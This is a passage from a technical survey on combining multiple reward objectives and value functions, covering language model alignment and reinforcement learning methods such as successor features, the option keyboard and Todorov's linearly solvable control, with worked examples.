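Shi and colleagues prove a bound for models that are only approximately optimal. Suppose that each tuned model's log-probability for every complete answer is within $L$ of the corresponding optimal model's, and that the divergence of the reference model from each tuned model and from each optimal one is at most $C$. Then the loss on the penalized objective, in units of $\beta$, is at most $2e^{C}L$.

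The bound applies to the whole-answer product. In the two-token example, both models are exactly optimal, so $L$ and the bound on the loss are both zero, but sampling token by token still loses about 0.31. Shi and colleagues write that they can switch to choosing tokens greedily "without much performance loss", but they concede in their conclusion that working at the token level may make the results worse.

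Their algorithm can also keep several partial answers and compare them later. Keeping two would be enough in the example, because the product is 0.20 for "b c" and only 0.06 for "a c". But in the main experiments they kept just one. Keeping a few more would help little if the conflict appeared hundreds of tokens after the choice that caused it.

In another experiment, the researchers combined a coding model with 7 billion parameters and two models with 13 billion, one tuned for safety and one for general answer quality. The method's derivation doesn't cover this case, because models of different sizes can't share a reference model. With roughly equal weights, the combination scored 55.7 on a set of reasoning problems, where no single model scored above 49.4. On a programming test it scored 22.0, below all three of its components, which scored 41.7, 27.4 and 26.2. Increasing the coding model's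 weight to 0.75 raised the programming score to 45.1. The researchers could not have predicted from the weights that the roughly equal combination would do better than its components on one test and worse on the other.

Some weights can also be negative, as long as they all add up to one. With a weight of 2 on a model tuned for better answers and −1 on one tuned for safer answers, the combination became more harmful than the first model alone. With weights of 3 and −2 it became even more harmful, while averaging the models' parameters produced only a repeated word. Evidently, a model tuned towards a reward also contains information that can be used to act against it.

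### Restoring the missing factor

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the problem with a small experiment in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They gave GPT-2, an early language model, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions that suited both. Multiplying the probabilities from the two prompts token by token put too little probability on "Carl Sagan". It put too much on phrases such as "a great guy", because each word is plausible under both prompts.

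Across 200 completions, the probabilities under a single prompt asking for a favorite "physicist and author" had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-answer product. Their correlation with the token-by-token product was 0.090, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Sequential Monte Carlo, a sampling method, can bring the results closer to the whole-answer product. The program writes several partial answers in parallel and gives each a weight, which falls whenever the models disagree about the next token. It occasionally drops partial answers with low weights and copies those with high ones. In the two-token example, ten partial answers might start with six "a"s and four "b"s. After the second token, each "a" answer has a weight of 0.199 and each "b" answer a weight of 1, so "a" has $1.19/5.19$ of the total weight, which is the correct 23%.

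The method approaches the exact product as the number of partial answers grows. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) reports that leaving out the weights made the approximation significantly worse in every domain tested.

A better approximation doesn't always improve results much. Chan and colleagues combined two prompts for the same model on a word-sorting task. With Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, the better prompt and the token-by-token product both gave 26.2% accuracy. The corrected product, using ten partial answers, gave 28.5%, though the confidence intervals for the two products overlap slightly. In a school mathematics test with a Qwen model, the two prompts gave 84.8% and 66.8%, and the corrected product gave 77.2%. The correction brings the samples closer to the intended mixture, but a mixture with a much weaker component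 may still do worse than the stronger component alone.

The correction also takes more time. With a Llama model, an answer took 0.33 seconds from the model alone, 1.93 seconds from the token-by-token product and 4.62 seconds with the correction. These experiments combined prompts and general-purpose models, not models tuned for separate rewards, so they test the approximation but provide little evidence about trade-offs between values.

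### Adding token-level value functions

An engineer can also leave the large model alone and learn the values separately. Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *MAVIS*, train one small value model for each objective and use the sum to adjust the reference model's probabilities:

$$\pi(a|s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i Q_i(s,a)\right).$$

Here $Q_i$ leaves out the reference model's log-probability for the current token, which the formula includes separately. Carleton and colleagues derive the whole-answer product, call it infeasible to compute, and use this rule instead. To save time, they evaluate only the tokens that are most likely under the reference model.

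Carleton and colleagues train each value model in rounds. In the first round, the value model estimates the reward an answer will get if the reference model finishes it. The value model then guides the generation of new answers, which provide the data for the next round. They prove that each round improves the policy if the values are exact, but the proof covers one objective at a time.

When the values are added, further rounds can make the mixture worse even as they improve training on each objective alone. In the first round, the value models all evaluate the same policy, the reference model, so their sum is exact. In the two-token example, this sum gives "a" a probability of 0.23, which is correct (partly by luck, since both answers that start with "a" have the same average reward). If further rounds brought each value model to the optimum for its own objective, the sum would give 0.6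 again.

The better forecasts seem to help more than the error they introduce hurts. Carleton and colleagues report that repeated rounds widened the range of trade-offs their method could reach. In tests that included a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the method found better trade-offs than combining separately tuned models did. It also outperformed a single value model that takes the weights as an input, which is a form of joint training.

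*Merge and Guide* (2025), however, reports that running several value models side by side and combining their outputs gave relatively poor control over the trade-off, and it merges them into a single value model instead. Merging parameters isn't guaranteed to work either, at least for tuned language models. Shi and colleagues prove that sometimes no average of the models' parameters gives the optimal policy for a mixture of rewards.

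## Priorities that change with the situation

The guarantees for successor features assume that the priority weights stay the same for a whole episode. But hunger, one of the examples used to motivate the method, grows while an animal walks towards its food and shrinks as the animal eats. The doughnut example from shard theory needs changing weights too.

An agent can easily recompute its values at every step with whatever weights apply at that moment. But multiplying the successor features by the present weights prices everything in the future as if those weights will last. If they change, what the agent will really receive on average is

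$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_t^\top w_t\right],$$

where $w_t$ is the weight vector that applies at step $t$.

### An agent that keeps turning back

Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor, two steps from the exit at either end, and must move left or right at every step. It has two goals, L and R. Leaving by the left exit gives a reward of 1 for L, and leaving by the right exit gives a reward of 1 for R. Only one goal counts at a time, and they alternate, starting with L. The policy library holds one policy that always walks left and one that always walks right, and the discount factor is 0.9.

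Generalized policy improvement (GPI) with the present weights gives these scores:

| Step | Goal that counts | Position | Score for left | Score for right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | L | Middle | 0.9 | 0.729 | Left |
| 1 | R | One step left of middle | 0 | 0.81 | Right |
| 2 | L | Middle | 0.9 | 0.729 | Left |

The agent turns back at every step and earns 0. If it had walked right from the start, it would have exited on its second step, when R counts, and earned 0.9. Turning back is also bad under the agent's initial priorities. At step 0 only the left exit matters, and the agent could reach it in two steps, but it turns back after one.

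This doesn't contradict the GPI theorem, which requires the stored policies' values to be calculated for the reward that the agent will actually receive. The proof relies on this condition because the agent's next action must maximize the same values that were used to score the present one. At step 0, the score of 0.9 for moving left is calculated as if L will still count at step 1, but at step 1 the agent maximizes its values for R instead.

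The theorem applies again if the state includes which goal counts and the agent values its policies by the rewards they will actually earn. From the middle at step 0, walking left is then worth 0 and walking right is worth 0.9, so the agent, using GPI, walks right. An engineer could arrange this by replacing the features with "left exit while L counts" and "right exit while R counts", each with a constant weight of 1. But the agent would have to relearn its forecasts if the schedule changed.

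Slow changes in the weights do less harm. If the weight vector moves by at most $\kappa$ per step, the error in a policy's value is at most $\kappa\,\phi_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\phi_{\max}$ is the length of the longest feature vector. At a discount of 0.9 this is $90\,\kappa\,\phi_{\max}$, and the bound from the GPI theorem is 20 times larger. The guarantee is therefore informative only if the weights move by less than about 1% of their length per step. Because this is a worst-case bound, an agent whose hunger changes slowly may still do well in practice.

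### The option keyboard

Another solution is to let the agent learn which weights to use. *The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) describes a method, first published in 2019, that splits the agent into two levels. The higher level, called the player, picks a weight vector. The lower level, called the keyboard, applies GPI with those weights until it selects a stop action. It then returns the discounted reward the agent actually received, and the player learns from that reward and picks again.

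The name comes from an analogy by Richard Sutton, in which each stored skill is a key and a weight vector that mixes several skills is a chord. Ordinary GPI with successor features keeps the same weight vector throughout, which is like playing "one endless 'chord'".

The weights stay fixed during a chord, so the GPI guarantee holds until the chord ends, but only for the mixture of rewards the player chose. The true reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum of the features, and performance on it depends on what the player learns.

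In the corridor, the player would learn to ask for R at step 0, even though only L counts then, because asking for R leads to 0.9 and asking for L leads to 0. The weights here are instructions to the lower level, and they can differ from what the agent is currently rewarded for.

Barreto and colleagues tested this on a task with changing needs. An agent moves around a 12-by-12 grid and eats three types of food, which supply one or both of two nutrients. Its stores of both nutrients fall at every step, and the reward for eating depends on how much it already has. In one scenario, each unit of the second nutrient earns a reward of 5 while the agent's level of that nutrient is between 5 and 25, and −1 outside that range. The agent observes its nutrient levels, so its needs are part of the state.

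The agent first learned one skill for each nutrient. The player could then seek, avoid or ignore each of the two nutrients, which gave it eight useful combinations. With $m$ nutrients there are $3^m$ combinations, too many to learn one by one. Barreto and colleagues compared this player with one that could use only the two original skills and with ordinary Q-learning. The relative performance of those two changed dramatically between the two scenarios, whereas the player with combinations did well in both. They had trained its keyboard for five million steps beforehand, though they think less than a tenth of that would have been enough.

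In a second test, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a target that moved each time the robot got there. The robot had learned to walk in three directions, 120 degrees apart, and each chord lasted eight steps. Players that could combine the three skills did much better than one that could only switch between them. Offering more directions slowed learning but improved the final result.

This test also compared GPI directly with adding soft Q-functions, the method of Haarnoja and colleagues. GPI did better, even when the stored skills were trained with an entropy bonus. However, the comparison allowed negative weights, which the bound for averaged soft values doesn't cover. A negative weight on walking east rewards walking west, but a Q-function for walking east contains little information about the best way to walk west.

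### Which policies the keyboard needs

In these experiments, the researchers chose the basic skills by hand. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) notes that earlier results also relied on hand-picked skills, and instead derives them from the agent's own record of which states follow which. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* examines which stored policies are enough for every linear task.

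In this version, the higher level can change the weights in every state. For example, in the hall with two exits, suppose the library holds only L's policy and R's policy, and both goals count equally. With plain GPI, the agent takes a side exit and earns 1. But if the higher level chooses weights of $(-1,-1)$ in the hall, each side exit scores −1, waiting scores −0.9 and stepping down scores −0.81. The agent steps down because that delays the supposed penalty longest. On the landing, the higher level switches to $(1,1)$, and the agent takes the lower exit and earns the optimal 1.35.

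So the agent behaves optimally for two rewarded goals by temporarily treating both as bad. Someone who inferred its reward from its current weights would wrongly conclude that both goals are penalized.

The method builds its library by repeating two steps. It first trains the higher level to perform as well as it can on a selection of tasks using the stored policies. It then looks for an action that would earn more reward than the one the higher level chose. If it finds one, no weights can produce that action from the current library, so the method trains a new policy for that task. It stops when it finds no such action.

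The paper proves that the finished agent is optimal for every linear task with non-negative weights that add up to one. The agent's library is never larger than the convex coverage set of Alegre and colleagues and is often smaller. In the hall, the coverage set has three policies, but the method could stop after training only the one for equal weights. With that policy, the agent chooses the left exit for weights of $(1,0)$, the right exit for $(0,1)$ and the stairs for $(1,1)$.

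The proof assumes that each stored policy is optimal for its own task and that training finds an optimal higher level whenever the library makes one possible. The second assumption is strong, because much of the difficulty now lies in learning the higher level instead of the library. However, errors in the stored forecasts matter less than they do for plain GPI. The higher level learns from the true reward, so it can compensate for a bad forecast as long as some weights still produce the best action.

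Another theorem covers rewards that are not linear in the features. The agent can still be optimal if, in every state, the best action is one that an optimal policy for some fixed weights would take. The alternating corridor meets this condition because the best step is always one that either L's policy or R's policy would take.

Some tasks with state-dependent weights remain out of reach. The paper proves this with a single choice among four outcomes, and these feature vectors reproduce the problem:

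| Outcome | Features | Weights that apply there | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second | (1, 2) | (−1, −1) | −3 |
| Third | (2, 1) | (−1, −1) | −3 |
| Fourth | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 |

The fourth outcome is best, but the agent has to choose before arriving, using one weight vector for all four. The feature vector $(1,1)$ is the average of the other three, so its score is always the average of theirs and never the highest, and adding policies can't change this.

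The paper also shows that if every state has at least one nonzero feature, state-dependent weights can represent any reward that depends only on the state. So if the weights can vary with the state without restriction, explaining an agent's behavior by its changing priorities doesn't rule out any such reward.

The experiments split the method's training budget equally between the higher level and the policies. On Minecart, a standard task with several objectives, the method came close to optimal with two or three stored policies. With a simulated robot arm, its lead over the coverage-set method grew as the number of target locations rose from two to eight. In a grid task, the agent had to collect every item of one type before touching any of the other type, which no fixed weights can express. The method solved this task, but an agent learning from scratch did not.

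The switching was clearest in a driving task, where the agent had to drive fast and keep to the right-hand lane. While that lane was occupied, the higher level kept its weights roughly constant and the agent followed a policy that sped up. After ten steps the agent moved right under a second policy, and ten steps later it returned to the first policy. This looks a lot like one value taking over from another when the situation changes, although the agent learned the switching separately to maximize one overall reward.

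### Rewards that shrink as the agent collects them

Priorities can also change because of what the agent has already consumed. In *A State Representation for Diminishing Rewards*, Moskovitz, Hromadka and colleagues (2023) study rewards that shrink with each visit to the place that provides them. If a place $s$ gives a reward of $\bar r(s)$ on the first visit, it gives $\lambda^n\,\bar r(s)$ after $n$ earlier visits, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The reward stays constant if $\lambda = 1$, and only the first visit gives a reward if $\lambda = 0$.

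Moskovitz and colleagues prove that no ordinary Bellman equation, based only on immediate rewards and the values of next states, can exist for such rewards. The reason is that visiting $s$ now reduces what later visits to $s$ will pay. The value of the next state doesn't reveal how much of it comes from returning to $s$, so the agent cannot tell how much to subtract. The correct equation needs an extra quantity:

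$$V^\pi(s) = \bar r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^\pi(s')\right] - \gamma(1-\lambda)\,\bar r(s)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi^\pi_\lambda(s',s)\right].$$

Here $\Phi^\pi_\lambda(s',s)$, called the $\lambda$ representation, is the expected discounted number of visits to $s$ starting from $s'$, with each visit counting $\lambda$ times as much as the one before. It satisfies a recursive equation, so an agent can learn it with standard methods.

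The difference is large even in simple cases. Suppose an agent can stay at a food patch or move to a neighboring one. Both patches start with a reward of 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. At a discount of 0.9, staying forever is worth $1/(1-0.45) \approx 1.82$, and alternating between the patches is worth about 3.19. The ordinary successor representation gives both plans a value of 10.

The new representation predicts future visits but doesn't record past ones, which weakens GPI. Suppose the two stored policies each go to one patch and stay there. From the first patch, staying one more step and then moving for good is worth 2.92, and moving at once is worth 2.64, so the agent stays. At the next step, with no memory of its visit, it makes the same calculation and stays again. It never leaves and earns 1.82, less than the 2.64 it would have earned from the other stored policy. An agent that remembered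 its visits would leave after three steps.

Moskovitz and colleagues add a term for this to their version of the GPI theorem. The term remains even when all the values and $\lambda$ are exact, and disappears only when rewards stop shrinking. Another term covers agents that have the wrong $\lambda$.

Moskovitz and colleagues tested GPI with four stored policies in a four-room building, where three places held rewards that halved at each visit. The agent with the correct $\lambda$ of 0.5 earned the most reward. With $\lambda$ set to 1 it stayed too long at each place, and with $\lambda$ set to 0 it left too early. The result was similar when the agent received camera images and its network used the last seven frames as a short-term memory. They also had an agent learn $\lambda$ from experience. They note that animals often stay too long at depleted patches, as an agent does when its $\lambda$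 is too high.

The theory covers rewards that deplete, but these reset only when a new episode begins, so the theory doesn't yet describe hunger that returns after a meal.

### Learning the values and their weights together

In the methods above, the agent has stored forecasts and something else supplies the weights. *Unified Policy Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* trains everything at once. A small network, the gate, turns the current goal $g$ into a vector $G$, which scales both a set of value functions and a set of primitive policies:

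$$Q(s,a,g) = \sum_k G_k(s,g)\,\phi_k(s,a), \qquad \mu(s,g) = \sum_k G_k(s,g)\,Y_k(s).$$

In this model, $\phi_k$ is a learned value function rather than a reward feature, $Y_k$ proposes an action, and $\mu$ is the agent's average action. Soft actor-critic trains the gate, the value functions and the primitive policies together. Its training target uses the gate's output in the next state. In principle, the summed value can therefore reflect changes in the weights that occur regularly in training, which a product of successor features and current weights can't do.

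In one test, the model controlled a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk in a given direction. During training, the direction changed every 100 steps, cycling through eight angles. The model learned faster than a deeper conventional network. Giving the values and the policies separate gates brought no measurable benefit. The robot could also walk in directions between the trained ones without further learning, with a limited loss of performance. Changing the size of $G$ by hand changed the robot's speed, although training had rewarded only movement in the right direction.

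To adapt quickly, the agent can freeze everything except $G$ and adjust $G$ from the rewards it receives. The researchers report that this worked in real time and did better than adjusting $G$ by a policy gradient, which changes the weights directly towards better-rewarded behavior. All the evidence comes from one robot and one kind of task.

The paper proves no bound on performance, and its claim that sharing $G$ keeps the summed value consistent with the blended policy isn't true in general. When both goals in the corridor count all the time, always walking left and always walking right are each worth 0.9, so an equal mixture of their values is also 0.9. But an agent that picks between the two policies at random at every step wanders back and forth, and its expected return is only about 0.76.

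The individual value functions are also hard to interpret as separate values. Training fits only their weighted sum to the reward, so $\phi_k$ need not predict the reward for any particular goal. One can mix the value functions with one another, do the same with the primitive policies, and adjust the gate to compensate, without changing any Q-value or action. So although the architecture is structured as one agent steered by context-dependent values, the agent's behavior doesn't determine what those values are.

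## Goals that differ only in their final reward: exact composition

In the methods for changing priorities, the weights at each moment come from a schedule, a player that learned to pick them, or a trained gate, rather than from the stored values. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) describes a class of control problems in which the weights for each situation follow from the component values. In these problems, the combined agent is also exactly optimal, however much its components disagree.

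Todorov's agent chooses the probabilities of its next state directly, rather than choosing from a list of actions. In each state $x$, the passive dynamics $p(x'|x)$ give the probability of each next state if the agent does nothing. The agent can replace these with any other probabilities $u(x'|x)$, as long as moves that are impossible under $p$ stay impossible. In each state it passes through, it receives a penalty equal to $q(x)$ plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $u$ from $p$. The episode ends in one of a fixed set of final states, each with its own final reward, and there is no discounting.

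In one of Todorov's examples, an agent can bias a coin and incurs a cost of 1 if the coin lands heads. Leaving the coin fair costs 0.5 on average, and forcing it to land tails costs 0.69. The best choice is to bias the coin so that it lands heads 27% of the time, for a total cost of 0.38.

### Why the solutions add

The optimal value of a state satisfies

$$V(x) = -q(x) + \max_u\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim u}\left[V(x') - \log\frac{u(x'|x)}{p(x'|x)}\right].$$

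This maximum has an exact formula, much like the one for a soft agent's policy. The agent multiplies the passive probability of each next state by $e^{V(x')}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Todorov calls $z(x) = e^{V(x)}$ the desirability of a state. In terms of $z$, the optimal policy and the Bellman equation are

$$u^*(x'|x) = \frac{p(x'|x)\,z(x')}{\sum_y p(y|x)\,z(y)}, \qquad z(x) = e^{-q(x)}\sum_{x'} p(x'|x)\,z(x').$$

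The Bellman equation no longer contains a maximum. It only multiplies the unknown desirabilities by fixed numbers and adds the results, so it is linear, and a weighted sum of two solutions is also a solution.

Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, a paper from the same year, applies this to several goals. The component problems must share their passive dynamics, state costs and final states, and differ only in their final rewards $R_k$. Suppose the final reward of the composite problem is

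$$R(x) = \log\sum_k w_k\, e^{R_k(x)}.$$

If a new goal's desirability is $\sum_k w_k z_k(x)$ at every final state, then by linearity it is the same sum at every other state. The agent therefore needs no further learning and has no later conflict to correct for.

### Shares that follow from the theorem

Putting this sum into the formula for the optimal policy gives a mixture of the component policies $u_k^*$:

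$$u^*(x'|x) = \sum_k m_k(x)\,u_k^*(x'|x), \qquad m_k(x) = \frac{w_k\,z_k(x)}{\sum_j w_j\,z_j(x)}.$$

Component $k$'s share depends on the average desirability of the next states, $\sum_{x'} p(x'|x)\,z_k(x')$, which equals $e^{q(x)}z_k(x)$ by the Bellman equation. The factor $e^{q(x)}$ cancels because all the components have the same state cost. Each component's share is therefore its weight times its desirability in the current state, divided by the sum of these products over all components.

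If two equally weighted components have log-desirabilities of −2 and −4, their shares are

$$\frac{e^{-2}}{e^{-2}+e^{-4}} \approx 0.88 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{e^{-4}}{e^{-2}+e^{-4}} \approx 0.12.$$

In a state where both log-desirabilities are −3, the same two components have equal shares.

These shares follow from the requirement that the combined agent be optimal, given only the component problems and the constant weights $w_k$. In the doughnut example from shard theory, by contrast, the bids for each situation are made-up inputs. Todorov describes the components as controllers "pursuing their own agendas". A component's share grows as its goal becomes easier to reach relative to the others.

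Suppose the agent is back in the middle of the corridor, two steps from the exit at each end. The passive dynamics move it left or right with equal probability, and each step has a reward of $-\log 2 \approx -0.69$, which halves the desirability. L's desirability is 1 at the left exit and 0 at the right exit, and R's is the reverse. Both weights are 1, so the composite agent gets the same final reward at either exit.

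| Position | Desirability for L | Desirability for R | L's share | Chance that the composite agent moves left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step left of middle | 0.268 | 0.018 | 0.94 | 0.875 |
| Middle | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One step right of middle | 0.018 | 0.268 | 0.06 | 0.125 |

The agent has no preference at the start, but its first step in either direction gives one component a share of 94%. It then usually continues to the nearer exit, whereas an agent with averaged values would dither.

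By Todorov's formula, the probability that an optimal agent follows a particular trajectory is also a mixture, weighted by the shares at the starting state. An agent that picked one component at random with these weights and followed it to the end would therefore produce each trajectory with the same probability. So the smoothly changing shares describe an agent pursuing one goal or the other rather than a compromise between them.

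The two agents would behave differently if something outside the model moved them. A committed agent pushed past the middle of the corridor would turn around, while the composite agent would recompute its shares and probably leave by the other exit. Todorov found this kind of switching in a preliminary model of arm movements with two targets. The composite controller moved the hand to one target or the other depending on the hand's starting position, and could change targets after a disturbance. Placing the targets closer together, or making the final costs less steep, would make the controller interpolate between them.

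### What the linear equation requires

Requiring a divergence cost is a restriction, but Todorov considers it mild because this cost reduces to the familiar quadratic cost of effort for continuous movements. He finds it more limiting that noise and control must be able to cause the same changes of state. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) call this the key restriction in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*. It excludes a robot that a crosswind can push sideways but that has no motor to push back. The control cost also depends on the noise, because deviating from nearly certain passive dynamics incurs a large divergence cost.

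Discounting also breaks the result. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the Bellman equation contains $z(x')^\gamma$ instead of $z(x')$, so it is no longer linear in $z$. Suppose two components each have a desirability of 0.5 at a final state, so that the composite has 1. One free step earlier, with a discount factor of 0.9, each component has about 0.54 and their sum is 1.07, but the composite's correct desirability is still 1.

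Todorov approximates ordinary problems by constructing a linear problem in which each ordinary action has its original cost. In a test where an agent decided how much to spend on repairing a machine, the resulting policy did 0.9% worse than the optimum, compared with 64% for a random policy. He had no general bound on the error.

### The soft maximum

Van Niekerk and colleagues carry the result over to soft Q-functions. Their agent chooses ordinary actions and pays a penalty, scaled by the temperature $\tau$, for departing from a reference policy. If the weights $w_k$ are non-negative and add up to one, and the reward at the goals is $\tau\log\sum_k w_k e^{r_k/\tau}$, then the optimal soft Q-function is

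$$Q^*(s,a) = \tau\log\sum_k w_k \exp\left(\frac{Q_k^*(s,a)}{\tau}\right).$$

This is a weighted soft maximum. Every episode ends at an absorbing goal, a state the agent can't leave, and the component rewards may differ only at those goals. Rewards are again undiscounted. The theorem also requires each action to have only one possible outcome in a given state, whereas Todorov's agent can face random outcomes.

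Todorov's agent can accept a penalty to change the odds of any possible outcome, while an ordinary agent can only choose an action and accept its odds. Suppose an agent can open a trapdoor that drops it, with equal probability, into a room with only L's exit or a room with only R's. Each exit gives a reward of 1 for its own goal and 0 for the other. The agent can also leave by a door that gives 0.8 for either goal. If reaching either goal is enough, the trapdoor is worth 1, because both rooms lead to a goal. But its value is only 0.5 under each component, so an agent that takes the maximum of the component values chooses the door, which is worth 0.8.

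In *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds on the Value Function*, Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni (2023) later derived the theorem without requiring the weights to add up to one. They leave open whether it extends to random outcomes. The trapdoor example shows that the same formula fails there, but some other exact rule might work.

As the temperature goes to zero, the soft maximum becomes an ordinary maximum and the weights stop mattering. A weight has the same effect as adding $\tau\log w_k$ to a component's values, so giving one component nine times the weight of another is worth 2.2 units of reward at a temperature of 1, but only 0.22 at 0.1. Van Niekerk and colleagues point out that an engineer can therefore use weights to favor one goal only if the agent acts somewhat randomly.

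Unlike the maximum in generalized policy improvement (GPI), this one uses the values that each component learned for its own old task. Such values could normally overestimate the return on the new task, but they don't here because the composite reward at each goal is the largest of the component rewards.

Van Niekerk and colleagues tested the theorem in their video game with colored shapes. Each step gives a reward of -0.1, and collecting a correct object gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. They trained one network to collect purple objects and another to collect blue ones, using only images of the screen. When the agent acted on the maximum of the two Q-functions, it took the shortest path to an object of either color, without further training. To test the weights, they set the temperature to 1 and combined the values for the beige square and the purple circle. Varying the weights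 in steps of 0.05 changed how often the agent collected each object.

They also report that training a single network to keep several goals open was difficult. Too much entropy made the agent's behavior extremely random, and too little made it lose some of the options. Learning one goal at a time and combining the values afterwards was much easier.

### One goal or the other, but not both

The composite reward at a final state is never less than $r_k + \tau\log w_k$ for any component $k$. With two equal weights and a temperature of 1, a final state that is perfect for L therefore has a composite reward at most 0.69 below its reward for L, however low its reward for R is. The rule therefore expresses "reach one of these goals". An agent that must satisfy both needs a rule under which failure on one goal can outweigh success on the other.

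Adding the rewards would do this, but adding rewards multiplies desirabilities, and the product of two solutions to a linear equation is generally not a solution. This is also why averaging soft Q-functions gives only an approximate "and". In their last experiment, van Niekerk and colleagues did get an agent to collect every object by letting the episode continue after each success. But the agent went for one object after another, and its values did not account for the best order.

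Using one component for each final state, rather than one for each goal, avoids this restriction because the weights can then produce any final reward. In the earlier example of the hall and landing, with a cost per step in place of the discount, an agent could have one component each for the hall's left exit, the hall's right exit and the landing's lower exit. Weights of $e^1$, $e^1$ and $e^{1.5}$ would then reproduce the total reward exactly, including the extra value of the lower exit. However, the components would represent places, and the two goals L and R would appear only in the weights.

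A problem can have thousands of final states, as in Todorov's example of a disk with 4,163 of them around its edge. He compressed the components with singular value decomposition, a standard method for approximating a large table by a few patterns, and 40 to 70 patterns gave good solutions in most of the disk. Some of the patterns contain negative desirabilities, so they aren't the values of any possible goal. Near the edge, the combined desirability was sometimes negative too, which leaves the value undefined.

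### Bounds for other problems

Exact composition is the special case of a more general result by Adamczyk and colleagues. Let $f$ be a function that turns several component rewards into one composite reward, such as a maximum, a minimum or a sum. They ask when the same function, applied to the component values, gives a bound on the composite value. In the ordinary setting without entropy, $f$ gives a lower bound if

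$$f\left(\max_a Q\right) \leq \max_a f(Q), \quad f\left(\mathbb{E}[V]\right) \leq \mathbb{E}\left[f(V)\right], \quad f(\gamma x) \leq \gamma f(x), \quad f(x+y) \leq f(x)+f(y).$$

These conditions correspond to the four operations in a Bellman backup: choosing the best next action, averaging over next states, discounting, and adding the reward. In each case, applying $f$ before the operation gives at least as much as applying it afterwards. The composite value therefore never falls below $f$ of the component values, however many backups the agent makes. If all four inequalities are reversed, $f$ gives an upper bound. The condition on averages matters only when outcomes are random.

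The maximum satisfies all four conditions. It remains exact when the agent chooses an action or discounts, but it can give too low a value when outcomes are random, as with the trapdoor, or when the components receive different rewards along the way. The assumptions of van Niekerk and colleagues exclude both cases, so their ordinary maximum is exact.

With a discount of 0.9 and one step between the trapdoor and an exit, each component values the trapdoor at 0.45, so the lower bound is 0.45. The other side of the bound adds a gap term $C$, the optimal value of a further task with the reward

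$$r_C(s,a) = f(r) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} f(Q(s',a'))\right] - f(Q(s,a)).$$

For the trapdoor, this is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 - 0.45 = 0.45$, and there is no further gap in either room. The upper bound is therefore 0.9, which happens to be the true value. In general, the agent has to learn $C$, so only one side of the bound is available without additional learning.

The minimum gives an upper bound, but an agent that acts on it can still behave badly, as the hall example shows. If the reward is the smaller of L's and R's, only the lower exit gives any reward. The minimum of the separately optimized values is 0.9 for waiting in the hall, higher than for any other action, so an agent that chose actions by it would wait forever. The true value of waiting is about 0.61, and the two-sided bound is 0 to 0.9.

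Adamczyk and colleagues measured the tightness of their bounds for soft values in small grids. When they varied how often the agent's moves went wrong, the bound was tightest when outcomes were nearly certain. In very random grids, the composed policy was still close to the optimal one, because departing from the reference policy gained little and both policies stayed near it. In another test, they averaged pairs of tasks with randomly placed rewards, 1,000 times for each setting. The bound was a close approximation when few squares held a reward but a poor one at a certain higher density.

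They also trained a network on a task where reaching either the left or the bottom edge of a grid was enough, using the maximum of two known Q-functions as a lower bound. In one version, the agent raised its estimates to the bound only when choosing actions in evaluation. It got high returns because either old solution was good enough for the new task, but the network's own values kept violating the bound long after the agent's performance levelled off.

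## Boolean task composition

The maximum of two value functions is an exact rule for "reach either of these goals", but not for "reach a goal that satisfies both" or "reach any goal except these". Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, give exact rules for "and", "or" and "not".

Boolean task composition keeps the restrictions under which van Niekerk and colleagues proved the rule for "or": actions have deterministic outcomes, there is no discounting, and tasks differ only in the final reward at each goal. The strictest version allows only two final rewards, a high one for wanted goals and a low one for unwanted ones.

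### Why the minimum of ordinary values fails

If the maximum expresses "or", the minimum is a candidate for "and". Suppose an agent stands at a crossing on a grid. A blue circle is one step left, a beige square one step right, a purple circle one step down and a blue square four steps up. Each step gives a reward of −0.1, and the episode ends when the agent reaches an object.

The agent has learned two tasks. Blue gives a final reward of 1 for either blue object and 0 for the others, and Square does the same for the two squares. The new task is "blue and square", which gives 1 only for the blue square.

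| Place | Move | Blue | Square | Minimum | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Left | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Crossing | Right | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Crossing | Down | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Crossing | Up | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| One step up | Up | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| One step up | Down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

At the crossing, the minimum correctly favors going up. One step later it favors going back down, so the agent walks up and down forever without collecting anything. Blue's value of 0.8 for going back comes from then taking the blue circle, while Square's comes from taking the beige square. Taking the minimum doesn't correct for this, because each ordinary value reflects only the nearest goal of its own task. At the crossing, both functions give going up a value of 0.7, which comes from turning back for a nearer object, so neither includes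 the 0.6 that the blue square is worth from there.

### One entry for each goal

Nangue Tasse and colleagues solve this with an extended value function, $\bar Q(s,g,a)$, which has a separate entry for each goal $g$ at which the agent might end. To learn the entry for $g$, the agent receives the task's usual rewards, except that ending at any other goal brings a large penalty $\bar r_{\min}$. The penalty must satisfy

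$$\bar r_{\min} \leq \min\left\{r_{\min},\ (r_{\min}-r_{\max})\,D\right\},$$

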